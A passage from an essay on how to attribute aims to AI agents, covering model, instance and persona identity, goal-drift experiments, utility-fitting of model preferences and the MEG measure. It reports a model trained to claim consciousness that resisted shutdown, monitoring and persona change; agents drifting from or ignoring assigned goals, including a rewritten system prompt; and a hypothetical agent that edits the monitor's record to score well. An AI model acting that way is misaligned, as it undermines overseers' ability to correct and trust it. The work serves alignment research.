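Some of this stored material resembles an intention. Researchers asked the language model Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before Claude had written any of its answer, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", a state representing "rabbit" became active and steered the line towards that ending. If a different model took over after "His hunger", it would receive those two words but not the stored plan, and might end the line with "habit". For this reason Beckmann and Butlin think a change of model brings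 a new mind, so they prefer the instance to the thread. Moving to another server with the same model loses much less, since the new server recomputes nearly the same states from the transcript.

An aim held only in inner states may end when the model changes, but one written in the transcript or notes may survive. If an instance of the website agent plans to replace a weak disk next week and the developer upgrades the model tonight, whether the plan survives depends on whether the instance wrote it down.

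### Personas and recognisable characters

An AI's persona can also change during a conversation, so Beckmann and Butlin add two candidates besides the instance. On the *instance-persona view*, a mind is the part of an instance during which one persona is active, so a conversation in which the persona changes contains two minds, one after the other. On the *model-persona view*, a mind is the set of mechanisms in a running model that contribute to its behaviour whenever a given persona is active. Every conversation in which the model shows that persona then involves the same mind.

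What a model favours seems to depend on its persona, which supports these views. Beckmann and Butlin describe a study by Gilg and colleagues in which one direction in a model's inner activity tracked how much the model liked a task. With the usual assistant persona, activity along this direction was strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email, but with an "evil" persona it was strong for phishing. If that is right, the question of what the model prefers may have no single answer until someone specifies the persona.

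Beckmann and Butlin also ran a small experiment on how a persona lasts from one reply to the next. They gave Qwen 3 32B a conversation that leads it to speak as a conscious being, then asked it ten times who it was. It called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. They then shifted the stored states from its earlier replies by about 15% along the direction that marks the assistant persona. With the same transcript, the model now called itself a "language model" all ten times. The results are preliminary and concern one model, but they suggest that a persona persists partly through these stored states, and that the transcript alone may not show which persona is active.

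People survive changes of personality, which counts against saying that a new persona is a new mind. The railway worker Phineas Gage became impulsive and irreverent after an iron rod passed through his brain, but we still normally regard him as the same man. Beckmann and Butlin answer that we may be relying on the continuity of his body, which has no close equivalent in AI systems. They find it harder to explain why a new persona, if it is a new mind, can draw on everything the model stored under the old one, since it would then be connected to another's mental life from the start. They do not rule out any of the three views.

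A persona may also have different aims from the model that displays it. The AI company Anthropic describes two opposing pictures. In one, the model is like a masked monster that plays the assistant for inscrutable reasons of its own. In the other, the model is more like an operating system running a simulation, with the assistant as a person inside it, and the model has no aims of its own to pursue through the assistant. Anthropic says it is unsure how completely personas explain the behaviour of AI assistants. Changing the persona would help to tell the two pictures apart, because in the first the model's own aims should persist whichever persona it displays.

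In *This Is So Claude!*, Loi (2026) separates the character entirely from the individual, so recognising the character doesn't mean meeting the same individual again. A listener may recognise an unfamiliar guitar solo as typical of David Gilmour without deciding who is playing, and a regular user may recognise a reply as typical of Claude without knowing which model or conversation it came from. The character can appear at once in a new conversation that inherits nothing from earlier ones, and it can disappear from a conversation that otherwise continues.

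Users who seem to recognise a stable character might only be reacting to the brand name or a few catchphrases. Loi proposes blind tests with the name and familiar phrases removed, but reports no results. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, make the bolder claim that characters can plausibly be real, psychologically continuous entities even when several model instances help produce them.

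### Aims of stages, patterns and groups

Many attributions of aims can be true whichever of these proposals is right. A *stage* is any stretch of a system's activity, such as one instance or the part of a conversation in which one persona is active. "This instance aims to restore the site" attributes an aim to a stage, over the situations that could arise before that stage ends, and implies nothing about the next instance.

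An attribution can also concern a pattern that many stages share, such as "instances started with this instruction aim to keep the site up". It has the same four parts as any other attribution, but the system is any stage of the stated kind, and the reliability is an average over all such stages. It doesn't imply that one system lasts through all the stages, just as saying that guard dogs bark at strangers doesn't imply that there is one lasting dog. Loi's distinction treats character in the same way. Attributing an aim to a shared pattern is enough for most predictions about what an AI system will do tomorrow.

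However, the average over stages doesn't show whether all instances fail occasionally or a few fail every time. Suppose that 1,000 instances each meet 20 faults, and that together they handle 95% of the 20,000 correctly. Every instance might mishandle one fault in twenty, or 950 instances might handle every fault correctly while the other 50 leave the site down every time. A tester who watched a single instance for longer could easily miss those 50, and would do better to start many instances and watch each briefly.

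Many instances of a model can serve one target without communicating, because they have the same weights and so tend to choose alike in similar situations. If a model slightly favoured its developer's software, 100,000 instances advising separate customers would each recommend it a little too often, and the developer's sales would rise much as if the instances had coordinated. But this is only the sum of similar choices. For the group itself to have an aim, some instances must also change what they do when others fail. They could do this without communicating too. For example, five instances running five copies of a website could each watch the traffic and take over visitors dropped by a failed copy. The agents in the Hugging Face incident wrote of a "collective" with aims, but the word alone doesn't show that they made up for one another's failures.

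### Aims that refer to the system itself

Anyone can check whether the site is up by visiting it, without deciding what the agent is or whether today's agent is the same one as yesterday's. But the aim "that I continue" has no definite content until something fixes what "I" refers to.

Three ordinary events illustrate this. The company might *copy* the website agent by starting a new instance on another server with the same instruction and notes, and shutting down the old instance. It might *reset* the agent by ending the current run and erasing the notes but keeping the instruction. Or it might *upgrade* the agent by giving the instruction and notes to a newer model.

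| What "I" refers to | Copied | Reset | Upgraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| This model | Continues | Continues | Stops here, but may run elsewhere |
| This instance | Ends | Ends | Ends |
| This character | Continues | Continues | Continues if the newer model displays it |
| The agent with its memory | Continues | Ends, or continues with amnesia | Continues |

On the model-persona view, the character's row would change, because a persona is tied to the mechanisms of a particular model and an upgrade replaces them. An agent that aimed to continue existing might therefore resist, welcome or ignore an upgrade, depending on what it thought it was.

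The aim that the site is up has the same target through all three events, so the only question is whether something still serves it. After the copy, the new instance has everything it needs to serve the aim. After the reset, the instruction remains, so the agent should still repair faults, but it will have lost its information about which supplier's disks fail. After the upgrade, the newer model may follow the instruction more or less reliably than the old one. If the agent's only final aim is that the site is up, it has reason to preserve whatever will keep the site up, which could well be its replacement.

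Copying causes a further difficulty if the company leaves the old agent running. Two agents then have the same notes, and both are equally continuous with the original, in Parfit's sense. They can't both be identical to the original, because they are two separate agents. If both aim for the site to be up, they can work together and nobody needs to decide which is the original. But if each aims "that I run the site", their aims conflict, although the same sentence expresses both.

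A system's own statements may not settle what its "I" refers to. Beckmann and Butlin describe work in which Chua and colleagues trained a model on just 600 short exchanges where it claimed to be conscious. The model then expressed a dislike of monitoring and shutdown, a desire for autonomy and resistance to changes in its persona. These attitudes don't amount to a single wish to survive, because shutting down a run leaves the weights intact, and the persona can change while the run continues. To learn what such a model aims to preserve, if anything, a tester would need to give it choices in which the run, the weights or the persona continues while one of the others ends.

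The answer might also vary with the prompt. Loi reports that Douglas and colleagues distinguish six coherent ways for an AI system to draw its own boundary: around its weights, an instance, a collective, a lineage of models, a character, or a whole system in its setting. They have tested whether models can adopt these boundaries and whether doing so changes their behaviour. Loi adds that adopting a boundary doesn't make it the true one. But to predict what a system will do to preserve "itself", we need to know which boundary it acts on.

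### Whether agents keep an assigned aim

An agent may stop serving its original aim even within one run. Researchers call this *goal drift* and usually measure it against the goal in the system prompt. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, placed agents in a simulated investment firm. The system prompt gave each agent one of two goals, either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received news articles and emails that favoured the opposite goal, but none ordered it to change its goal. Each run had 30 steps, each representing a quarter of a year.

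The researchers scored drift from 0 to 1 by comparing the share of its budget that an agent invested in line with its goal with and without the pressure. If the share fell from 80% to 60%, the score was 0.2. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 runs in each condition. Agents given only a plain statement of their goal drifted by 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and by 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Nearly all of this drift disappeared when the prompt called the goal the agent's "one and only goal" and told the agent to ignore the alternative.

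In a harder test, agents first pursued profit as an instrumental aim, a step towards reducing emissions, and then had to recognise when to switch back. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its purchases in any of 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens of seeking profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Agents generally did worse at selling the shares they already held than at choosing what to buy.

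Arike and colleagues tested whether agents drifted because the instruction was too far back in the text. When they filled the same length of text with a single repeated token, drift was mostly much lower. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier replies with meaningless ones, drift rose with the number of meaningless replies. This suggests that agents tend to continue the pattern of their own past behaviour, though most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

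Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the investment experiment with newer models. They used a score that an agent could bring back to zero by correcting itself:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (A − B) / total budget

Here A is the money in shares that fit the assigned goal and B is the money in shares that oppose it. An agent with a quarter of its budget in opposing shares and the rest in fitting ones scores 0.25. GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all stayed at about zero over 30 steps of pressure.

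The researchers then let GPT-4o-mini drift for 30 steps and had each newer model continue from its transcript for ten more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash went on drifting. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a longer version, in which the instructions changed the goal after 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered. Most of the others recognised the right goal and put new money into the right shares, but kept the wrong ones they had inherited.

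These results link how long an aim lasts to which system has it. The weights changed at the handover and the instruction stayed the same, but several agents then acted differently depending on the transcript another model had left. Their drift belonged to the thread, in Chalmers's sense, at least as much as to the model now running. The website agent's notes could have a similar effect. If one instance wrote that short outages at night were acceptable, later instances might act on that even though the operator never said it.

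The inheritance was weaker in a simulated emergency room, where Menon and colleagues had agents order the queue. The agents were told to put insured patients first but faced pressure to go by medical need. After taking over from a drifting GPT-4o-mini, all the newer models except Qwen3-235B largely recovered. This may be because the task involved simpler choices than trading did, because the models had different leanings about patients than about shares, or both.

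Another of their experiments tests Paul Christiano's point that a user can change a system's aim by changing the prompt. After the agents had sought profit for 15 steps, the researchers rewrote the system prompt to require low emissions and left the rest of the history in place. The GPT and Gemini models reliably switched. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit, while Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning usually switched. So Christiano's point held for only some of these agents. Those that kept seeking profit may not have noticed the new prompt, or may have given the history more weight, and the results don't show which.

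Pressure can also move an agent more easily towards one value than towards the opposing one. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents 12 programming tasks in a row under a standing rule, and ran each condition ten times. In some conditions, the code contained comments arguing against the rule. When the rule put speed ahead of a security check and the comments argued for security, GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first but broke it in every run by the ninth task. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 mostly kept to it. When the rule put security first and the comments argued for speed, GPT-5 mini drifted far less. GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 also abandoned a rule that required releasing user records with names attached when comments argued against it, whereas Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from protecting privacy.

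Nobody had assigned security as an aim in the runs where GPT-5 mini drifted towards it. The direction of the drift is therefore some evidence that the model acquired this aim in training, in which case other agents built on it might have it too. But some of the comments read like orders, including a notice that outside auditors had found a critical privacy breach and that the practice must stop immediately. An agent that aimed to serve its company might reasonably obey such a notice over an older rule. Its aim would then have lasted through all 12 tasks, and only its view of what the company wanted would have changed.

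## Stating the aim and testing it in changed situations

The coding agents that obeyed the privacy notice may have aimed to protect people's data, or to serve their company as they understood its wishes. A tester could find out which by changing the notice. If it said that the auditors now required a name on every record, an agent that aimed to protect the data should resist, while one that aimed to serve the company should comply. The test works only if someone has first written down both aims in enough detail to predict different responses.

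### Why some aim always fits

Without any limit on what counts as an aim, every system has one that fits it perfectly. Suppose we define a utility function for the website agent like this:

u(h, a) = 1 if the agent would do a after the history h, and 0 otherwise

Here *h* is everything that has happened so far and *a* is an action. The agent always gets the full score, because we copied the scores from its behaviour. An agent that crashed the site every day would also get the full score on a function copied from its own behaviour.

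A common argument for expecting AI systems to pursue goals starts from circular preferences. A woman who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea might pay a penny for each swap and end up with the drink she started with, three pence poorer. A capable system should avoid such losses, and a system consistent enough to avoid them acts as if it were maximising expected utility. Many people concluded that capable systems would pursue goals. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019) that no argument of this kind shows that an agent must have goals, since it may not be maximising any simple function. In a comment under his post, Adrià Garriga-alonso observed that even a screwdriver maximises something, such as passing on the turning force applied to it. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*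 gives a similar example, a creature that only twitches.

A LessWrong reply, *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but says it misses an important connection between consistency and goal-directed behaviour. Whether there is such a connection depends on what the utility function covers. The woman's three swaps are a clear loss if it covers only which drink she has and how much money. But if it covers whole histories, she may enjoy swapping, and nobody can show that she lost anything. So we can infer little about a system's aims from its consistent choices until we specify which outcomes those choices are about.

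An attribution is therefore informative only if it picks out a real pattern in Dennett's sense and predicts new cases. For the website agent's log of 10,000 actions, we can estimate how much shorter the attribution is than the full record. A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the agent chose among eight possible actions each time, a full list of its choices takes 3 bits per action, or 30,000 bits. If we instead describe the agent as a competent engineer with 300 exceptions, we need about 1,900 bits to identify the exceptions and about 800 more to record what the agent did in those cases. The total is under a tenth of the full list, but it leaves out the explanation of what a competent engineer would do, which is short only if the reader already knows.

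The copied utility function is no shorter than the list of actions, because it contains the whole list. It also doesn't predict action 10,001, which we can add only after seeing what the agent does. A less obvious version of the same mistake is to add an exception to the stated aim after each failed prediction, so that the agent is said to aim to keep the site up except on Sundays, or except when the operator is abroad. A tester can guard against this by specifying the aim, the range of situations and the expected reliability before she sees the results.

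### Setting rival aims against one another

The take-down order would distinguish between the website agent's three candidate aims, but a tester can also learn something about them from less drastic changes, such as putting an obstacle in the agent's way, giving it a new means of succeeding, or rewording an instruction.

| Change | Obey the operator | Keep the site up | Score well |
|---|---|---|---|
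| Obstacle: the checkout and the status page fail together, and the agent can repair only one at first | Repairs the checkout | Repairs the checkout | Repairs the status page |
| Means: during an outage, the agent can edit the monitor's record | Repairs the site and leaves the record alone | Repairs the site and leaves the record alone | Edits the record |
| Wording: the operator says "take the site down", or says that no page should load for anyone | Closes everything both times | Keeps the site up both times | Leaves the status page up both times |

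Suppose the tester starts by giving each aim a probability of one third. She thinks an agent with either of the first two aims would repair the checkout first in 80% of such cases, and an agent that aimed to score well would do so in 10%. The agent then repairs the checkout first in three separate trials. The probability of this result is 0.8³ = 0.512 under each of the first two aims and 0.1³ = 0.001 under the aim of scoring well. The probability that the agent aims to score well therefore falls from a third to about 0.1%, while the other two aims remain equally likely, at just under 50% each.

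That result depends on the 10% figure being accurate. If the agent recognised the trials as tests and guessed that the developer would be watching the checkout, an aim to score well would also give it a reason to repair the checkout. The tester would then need trials that the agent couldn't distinguish from ordinary work, or a fault that the developer couldn't notice.

Giving the agent new means can also help separate an aim from a mistaken belief, such as the belief that the take-down order is a forgery. If the tester lets the agent confirm the order with the operator, an agent that wants to obey has a good reason to check. If it gets confirmation and still leaves the site up, belief in a forgery no longer explains its behavior.

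Changes of wording need more care because sentences that look equivalent may differ in meaning. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) points out that if a reader could legitimately understand two paraphrases differently, different responses to them aren't evidence of failure. It uses pairs of moral questions that differ only in a negation, so the researchers can specify in advance how the two answers should relate. All three aims in the table predict the same act under both wordings, so if the agent closed the site after one wording and kept it up after the other, none of the three would be right as stated.

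*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* likewise makes controlled changes to an agent's environment.

### Measuring how well an aim predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this kind of prediction into a number. They start from Dennett's intentional stance. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* or MEG, compares two predictions of a system's behaviour. One comes from a noisy optimiser, an imaginary agent that pursues the candidate aim with some degree of skill. The other comes from guessing, with every option equally likely. The score is the amount by which the noisy optimiser predicts better:

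MEG_U(π) = max over π′ in Π_U of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | O_D) − log (1 / n_D) ) ]

- π is the system's *policy*, the probability with which it takes each action given what it observes.
- U is the candidate utility function.
- Π_U is the set of noisy optimisers of U. For each average utility that is possible, it contains the most random policy that achieves it.
- D is one of the system's decisions, O_D is the information the decision depends on, and n_D is the number of options.
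- E_π is the average over what the system actually does.

The set Π_U includes optimisers at every level of skill, so a clumsy system can still get a positive score. When there is a single decision, a noisy optimiser has this form:

π_β(d | s) = exp(β × EU(d, s)) / Σ exp(β × EU(d′, s))

Here *s* is the situation, EU(d, s) is the expected utility of option *d* in it, and the sum runs over all the options *d′*. β measures how reliably the optimiser picks the better option. When β is zero, the optimiser chooses at random, and as β grows, its choices approach those of a perfect optimiser.

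MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of a small maze. A piece of cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The mouse sees where the cheese is, then moves left or right. The candidate utility function gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The noisy optimiser that predicts this best has β = ln 2, for which exp(β) is 2 and exp(−β) is 0.5. It goes to the cheese with probability 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8, exactly as the mouse does. With logarithms to base 2, which give a score in bits, the calculation is

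0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 − log₂ 0.5 = −0.72 + 1 = 0.28

MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so they report the same quantity as 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 1 bit, the maximum for one choice between two options, and one that goes to it half the time scores 0.

Scores from separate decisions add up. Over ten such choices the perfect mouse scores 10 bits, so its behaviour is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as probable if it is seeking the cheese as if it is moving at random. When we compare scores from different tasks, we therefore need to consider the number of choices in each, because 3 bits is a strong score for three left-or-right choices but a weak one for a hundred.

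MEG's score also stays the same if we double every utility, because the best-fitting β then halves. A simpler method that fixed β at 1 would make the perfect mouse look more goal-directed when cheese was worth +2 and missing it −2, even though the mouse had done nothing different.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues note that the mouse could get a negative score instead, but they leave the measure unsigned for simplicity. Anyone using the measure therefore has to check whether the agent is pursuing the aim or avoiding it, because an agent that reliably crashed a website could score as highly as one that reliably kept it up.

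### When the range is too narrow

Suppose a mouse always goes left. If the cheese is always on the left, the mouse always gets it, so its behaviour fits the aims "cheese" and "left" equally well. We can distinguish the two aims by putting the cheese on a random side. The mouse then reaches the cheese half the time, and no model of it as a noisy optimiser of "cheese" predicts its choices better than guessing.

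| Mouse | Cheese always left: score for "cheese" | Cheese always left: score for "left" | Random side: score for "cheese" | Random side: score for "left" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes left | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always goes to the cheese | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0 |

We should be cautious about the one-bit score for "left", because "left" describes the mouse's own action. MacDermott and colleagues warn that if we allow a wide enough class of utility functions, any system that chooses without randomness gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, which is Shah's problem again. For the same reason, they think measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would not be very insightful. We could test a more informative hypothesis by replacing "left" with a place, such as the west end of the maze,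 and turning the mouse round before it starts. If the mouse aims for the west end, it should now go right, and if it has a habit of turning left, it should end up in the east.

The same confusion occurred in an experiment on goal misgeneralisation by Di Langosco and colleagues (2022). They trained an agent in mazes that contained keys and chests, and rewarded it for opening chests, each of which used up a key. During training there were more chests than keys, so nearly every key was useful. In mazes with more keys than chests, the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for. If a maze has three keys and ten chests, an agent that aims to collect keys and one that aims to open chests will both collect all three keys. With ten keys and three chests, the second agent needs only three of the keys. A tester who had seen only the first kind of maze could easily have reported that the agent aimed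 to open chests.

MacDermott and colleagues prove a theorem that explains why such mistakes are easy to make. If a system can affect a later result only through an intermediate step, its score for the step is at least as high as its score for the result, when we consider every utility function over each. For example, if the website agent can affect its weekly grade only through the monitor's record and the count of complaints, it must look at least as strongly directed at those records as at the grade. In such a case, we can't tell from behaviour whether the intermediate step is a final aim or an instrumental one. One remedy is to change how the parts are connected, for instance by telling the agent that this week's grade will depend on something else.

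The score applies only to the range of situations in which it was measured. MacDermott and colleagues say that it can change when the situations do, and that two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if one different move at the start leads them into different parts of an environment. They also say that a log of past behaviour isn't enough to compute the score, because the method requires running other policies in the same environment to see what they would achieve. That is simple in a small maze, but for the website agent it would require a realistic simulation of the site, the customers and the operator, and the calculation might still be too large to carry out.

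### Consistent preferences in language models

A tester can also ask a language model which outcomes it prefers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes drawn from a set of 500 short descriptions, including receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid striking the Earth. The models had to choose between the two outcomes by answering "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders and, in most experiments, asked each question ten times.

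They then looked for a utility function that would account for the answers. Because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, they gave each outcome *x* an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which measures how much its utility fluctuates. The probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is then

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *x* has an average of 1, *y* has an average of 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

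In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled groups of three outcomes formed a circle like the tea drinker's. Random answers would produce one in a quarter of cases. The fitted utilities also predicted larger models' preferences more accurately. The fit passes the test for trivial fits because the 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, while the utility function uses only 1,000 numbers, and Mazeika and colleagues checked it against comparisons they hadn't used to fit it.

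*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, on outcomes about religion, animals, countries and policy. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the comparisons the researchers had held back, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and subject. It seems well established that the models' answers are consistent.

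It is less clear whether these preferences are aims, because the answers show what a model chooses when asked to compare descriptions. Mazeika and colleagues went a little further and asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. That is much better than chance when there are many paintings, but a model gives up nothing by naming one. In the experiment in *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, models did no better work when it would bring about outcomes they had favoured, which is a reason to doubt that such answers reveal much about what models will work for.

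A model's verbal answers can depend on how the question is asked. GPT-4o's comparisons implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues say that the same model, if asked outright, may deny preferring one country's people to another's. They conclude that the comparisons expose a hidden preference, but the model could instead have different tendencies for the two kinds of question. A test in which GPT-4o had to allocate something between people in the two countries would be better evidence of its aims than either kind of answer.

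Mazeika and colleagues tested several superficial changes to the questions on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the labels "A" and "B", asked which option the model would "select" instead of which it would "prefer", and put the questions after long passages of programming work. The fitted utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes.

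The order of the options had more effect. When models had no firm preference, some tended to choose the same letter whichever outcome it stood for. GPT-4o often favoured "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as expressing indifference when a model has to choose, and they found that averaging over the two orders made the utilities fit much better. Their interpretation is plausible, but the improved fit is weak evidence for it, because averaging would also cancel the habit if it were just a flaw in how the model answers.

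Other changes of wording change models' choices much more. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) tested 82 models, which could not communicate with each other, on a vote in which an individual's interests conflicted with the group's. The models received two logically equivalent descriptions of the vote, 20 times each. They chose option B in 4.3% of trials when the description emphasised the risk to the individual, and in 68.8% when it emphasised cooperation. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) uses similar changes to compare models' stated principles with their choices in particular scenarios. In one scenario, the researchers alter the description of a medical programme in which "100 individuals are saved".

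The stable and unstable results are compatible, because Mazeika and colleagues mostly changed the question while keeping the two outcomes fixed, whereas the voting study changed its description of the situation. The voting result may also involve beliefs, not only preferences. In a threshold vote, the outcome depends on whether enough others choose the same option, and a voter who reads a cooperative description might reasonably expect others to cooperate. To separate beliefs from preferences, a tester could state how many others will choose B and then change the wording again. If the models' choices still moved by 60 percentage points, a preference between the outcomes would explain very little of their behaviour in that range.

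### Is there an objective measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that measures such as MEG capture only how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. Most of their objections use modified versions of the mouse example.

Rajcic and Søgaard first take the cheese away. A mouse that wants cheese now has no best strategy, so its behaviour may look like random wandering. They conclude that the behavioural definition is too permissive, because it would count any agent as directed towards anything the agent can't influence. MacDermott and colleagues can reply that the score in this maze is 0 because the mouse can't affect whether it gets cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard answer that 0 is also the highest score available there, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese.

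This objection is strong against the verbal definition, under which a system has an aim to the extent that the aim predicts its behaviour well. It is weaker against the formula, where a value of 0 means that the behaviour gives no evidence either way. Stating the range of situations a claim covers answers the rest of the objection. The claim that the mouse seeks cheese covers mazes with cheese that the mouse can reach, so an empty maze is a poor test of it, just as a week without faults is a poor test of the website agent.

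They also replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Again, we learn about the mouse's aim only by adding situations in which its choice makes a difference. They also give the example of a stone that craves cheese but can't move. This example concerns ability, and they mention a measure that estimates a system's ability separately.

Their objection about how finely to specify an aim is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese or any piece, to eat now or to keep for later, or it might only want to stop being hungry. The general problem, as they state it, is to distinguish an aim with certain conditions from an aim with the same conditions plus one more. Someone who wants to win a tennis match will often play the same way as someone who wants to win it by a wide margin.

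One experiment by MacDermott and colleagues shows this happening. Their agent crossed a 4-by-10 grid towards a goal, along the edge of a cliff, while wind sometimes pushed it towards the drop. They enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and examined the best policy for each size. The larger the goal, the less the agent's behaviour counted as evidence that it sought that goal, since more policies would have reached it. But the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so it still scored highly for the narrower aim of reaching only those, although the researchers had rewarded it equally for all the goal squares.

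Stating the range of situations answers part of this objection. If two aims require different acts somewhere in that range, a test can tell them apart. For example, we could block the nearest goal squares and see whether the agent goes to the others. If the two aims require the same acts throughout the range, someone who cares only about those situations can use either. Testing can also work when there are many possible aims. Ten optional conditions, such as "fresh" or "today", give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of an aim, but if the conditions don't affect one another, ten well-chosen tests can be enough to find the right one.

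Somebody still has to think of the conditions to test. MacDermott and colleagues concede that a score may be misleadingly low if a system aims at something nobody measured, and that it may depend on how finely we divide the outcomes. Using a range of situations doesn't tell us which aim we failed to consider. If nobody suspected that the website agent cared about its grade, no one would arrange for the checkout and the status page to fail together.

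Rajcic and Søgaard's third main objection adds a second mouse. Each mouse can smell the cheese and observe the other's decision, and they move at the same time, so each decision depends on the other. This creates a loop in the causal diagram, and MEG requires a diagram without loops. Letting one mouse move first removes the loop, but if that mouse walks away from the cheese, the second still has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. That decision may depend on what the first mouse expects the second to think. The calculations also grow quickly. If each mouse makes ten left-or-right choices, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations of moves.

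A tester can avoid much of this by controlling the second mouse. If that mouse follows a fixed script, it is part of the first mouse's environment, so she can measure the first mouse as before, then change the script and measure it again. Someone could similarly test the website agent against an attacker that sends junk traffic on a set schedule. But the resulting attribution covers only scripted attackers. A real attacker who learns from the agent's defences may lead it into situations that no script contained, and the agent may also behave differently because it expects the attacker to learn. Stating the range that the attribution covers makes clear that such attackers are left out, but not how the agent would behave against them. This seems to me the most serious of the objections for agents that adapt to one another.

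Looking inside a system doesn't obviously avoid these problems. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard take this as evidence that networks don't encode goals directly, since many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. Mazeika and colleagues had some success using the activity inside language models instead of the weights. They fitted utilities to a model's answers, and could then predict an outcome's utility from the model's internal states as it read a description of that outcome. The predictions were better for larger models. This suggests that a model's internal states contain some information about its preferences, but that information concerns the same answers, so the same doubt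 remains about whether those preferences guide action.

Rajcic and Søgaard propose that researchers put agents in realistic simulations and observe how their behaviour develops, without first attributing goals to them. Researchers would look at features such as persistence and sensitivity to norms. Rajcic and Søgaard are also open to using measures of goal-directedness as practical tools, provided that people state the assumptions and use the measures only in appropriate settings. In practice, their simulation approach is close to testing rival aims in changed situations, and it has the advantage of letting several agents adapt to one another.

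They are right that measurement can't determine which outcomes, situations and rival aims to consider. Once people have chosen these, two testers who follow the same procedure should get the same score, apart from sampling error, and either can turn out to be wrong about the agent. People can base the choice on the purpose of the attribution. An operator who may one day close his shop needs a range of situations that includes his ordering the agent to take the site down, even if the agent's aim looks simpler and scores higher without that situation.

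## Telling a missing aim from a missing ability

In the fifth month the furniture company's database fails, and the site is down for six hours. The agent tries two repairs, neither of which works, and then waits for the supplier to fix the fault. If the agent didn't know how to restore the database, it would have failed whatever its aim, so the operator couldn't conclude from the failure that it doesn't aim to keep the site up.

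It is also a mistake to take success as proof of the intended aim, since the agent could have made the same prompt repairs just to get a good grade. Ability matters to both this error and the opposite one, because weak systems fail at things they aim for, and strong systems can succeed at things they pursue only as a means to something else.

### Measuring ability separately

The operator could measure the agent's ability by testing each step of a repair separately. Suppose a database repair has three steps (finding the fault, restoring a backup and checking the restored data), and the agent gets each right in 90% of tests. If the steps don't affect one another, it should complete all three in 0.9³, or about 73%, of outages. If it completes 70%, lack of skill explains nearly all its failures, but if it completes only 30%, it is doing much worse than it could.

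Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, applied this method to eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Their score is

GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_able − R_random)

R_actual is the model's average result on a task, R_random is the average result of choosing at random, and R_able is the best average the model could reach with the abilities it showed in separate tests. A score of 1 means the model makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance. A score above 1 would mean the testers had underestimated its abilities.

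The models worked with simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. They could measure a block as often as they liked, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. For an 8 cm block, one reading is typically off by about 0.8 cm, and the average of 16 readings by about 0.2 cm. A good estimate therefore takes persistence more than skill. There were four tasks:

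- *Information gathering*: measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them.
- *Cognitive effort*: given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible.
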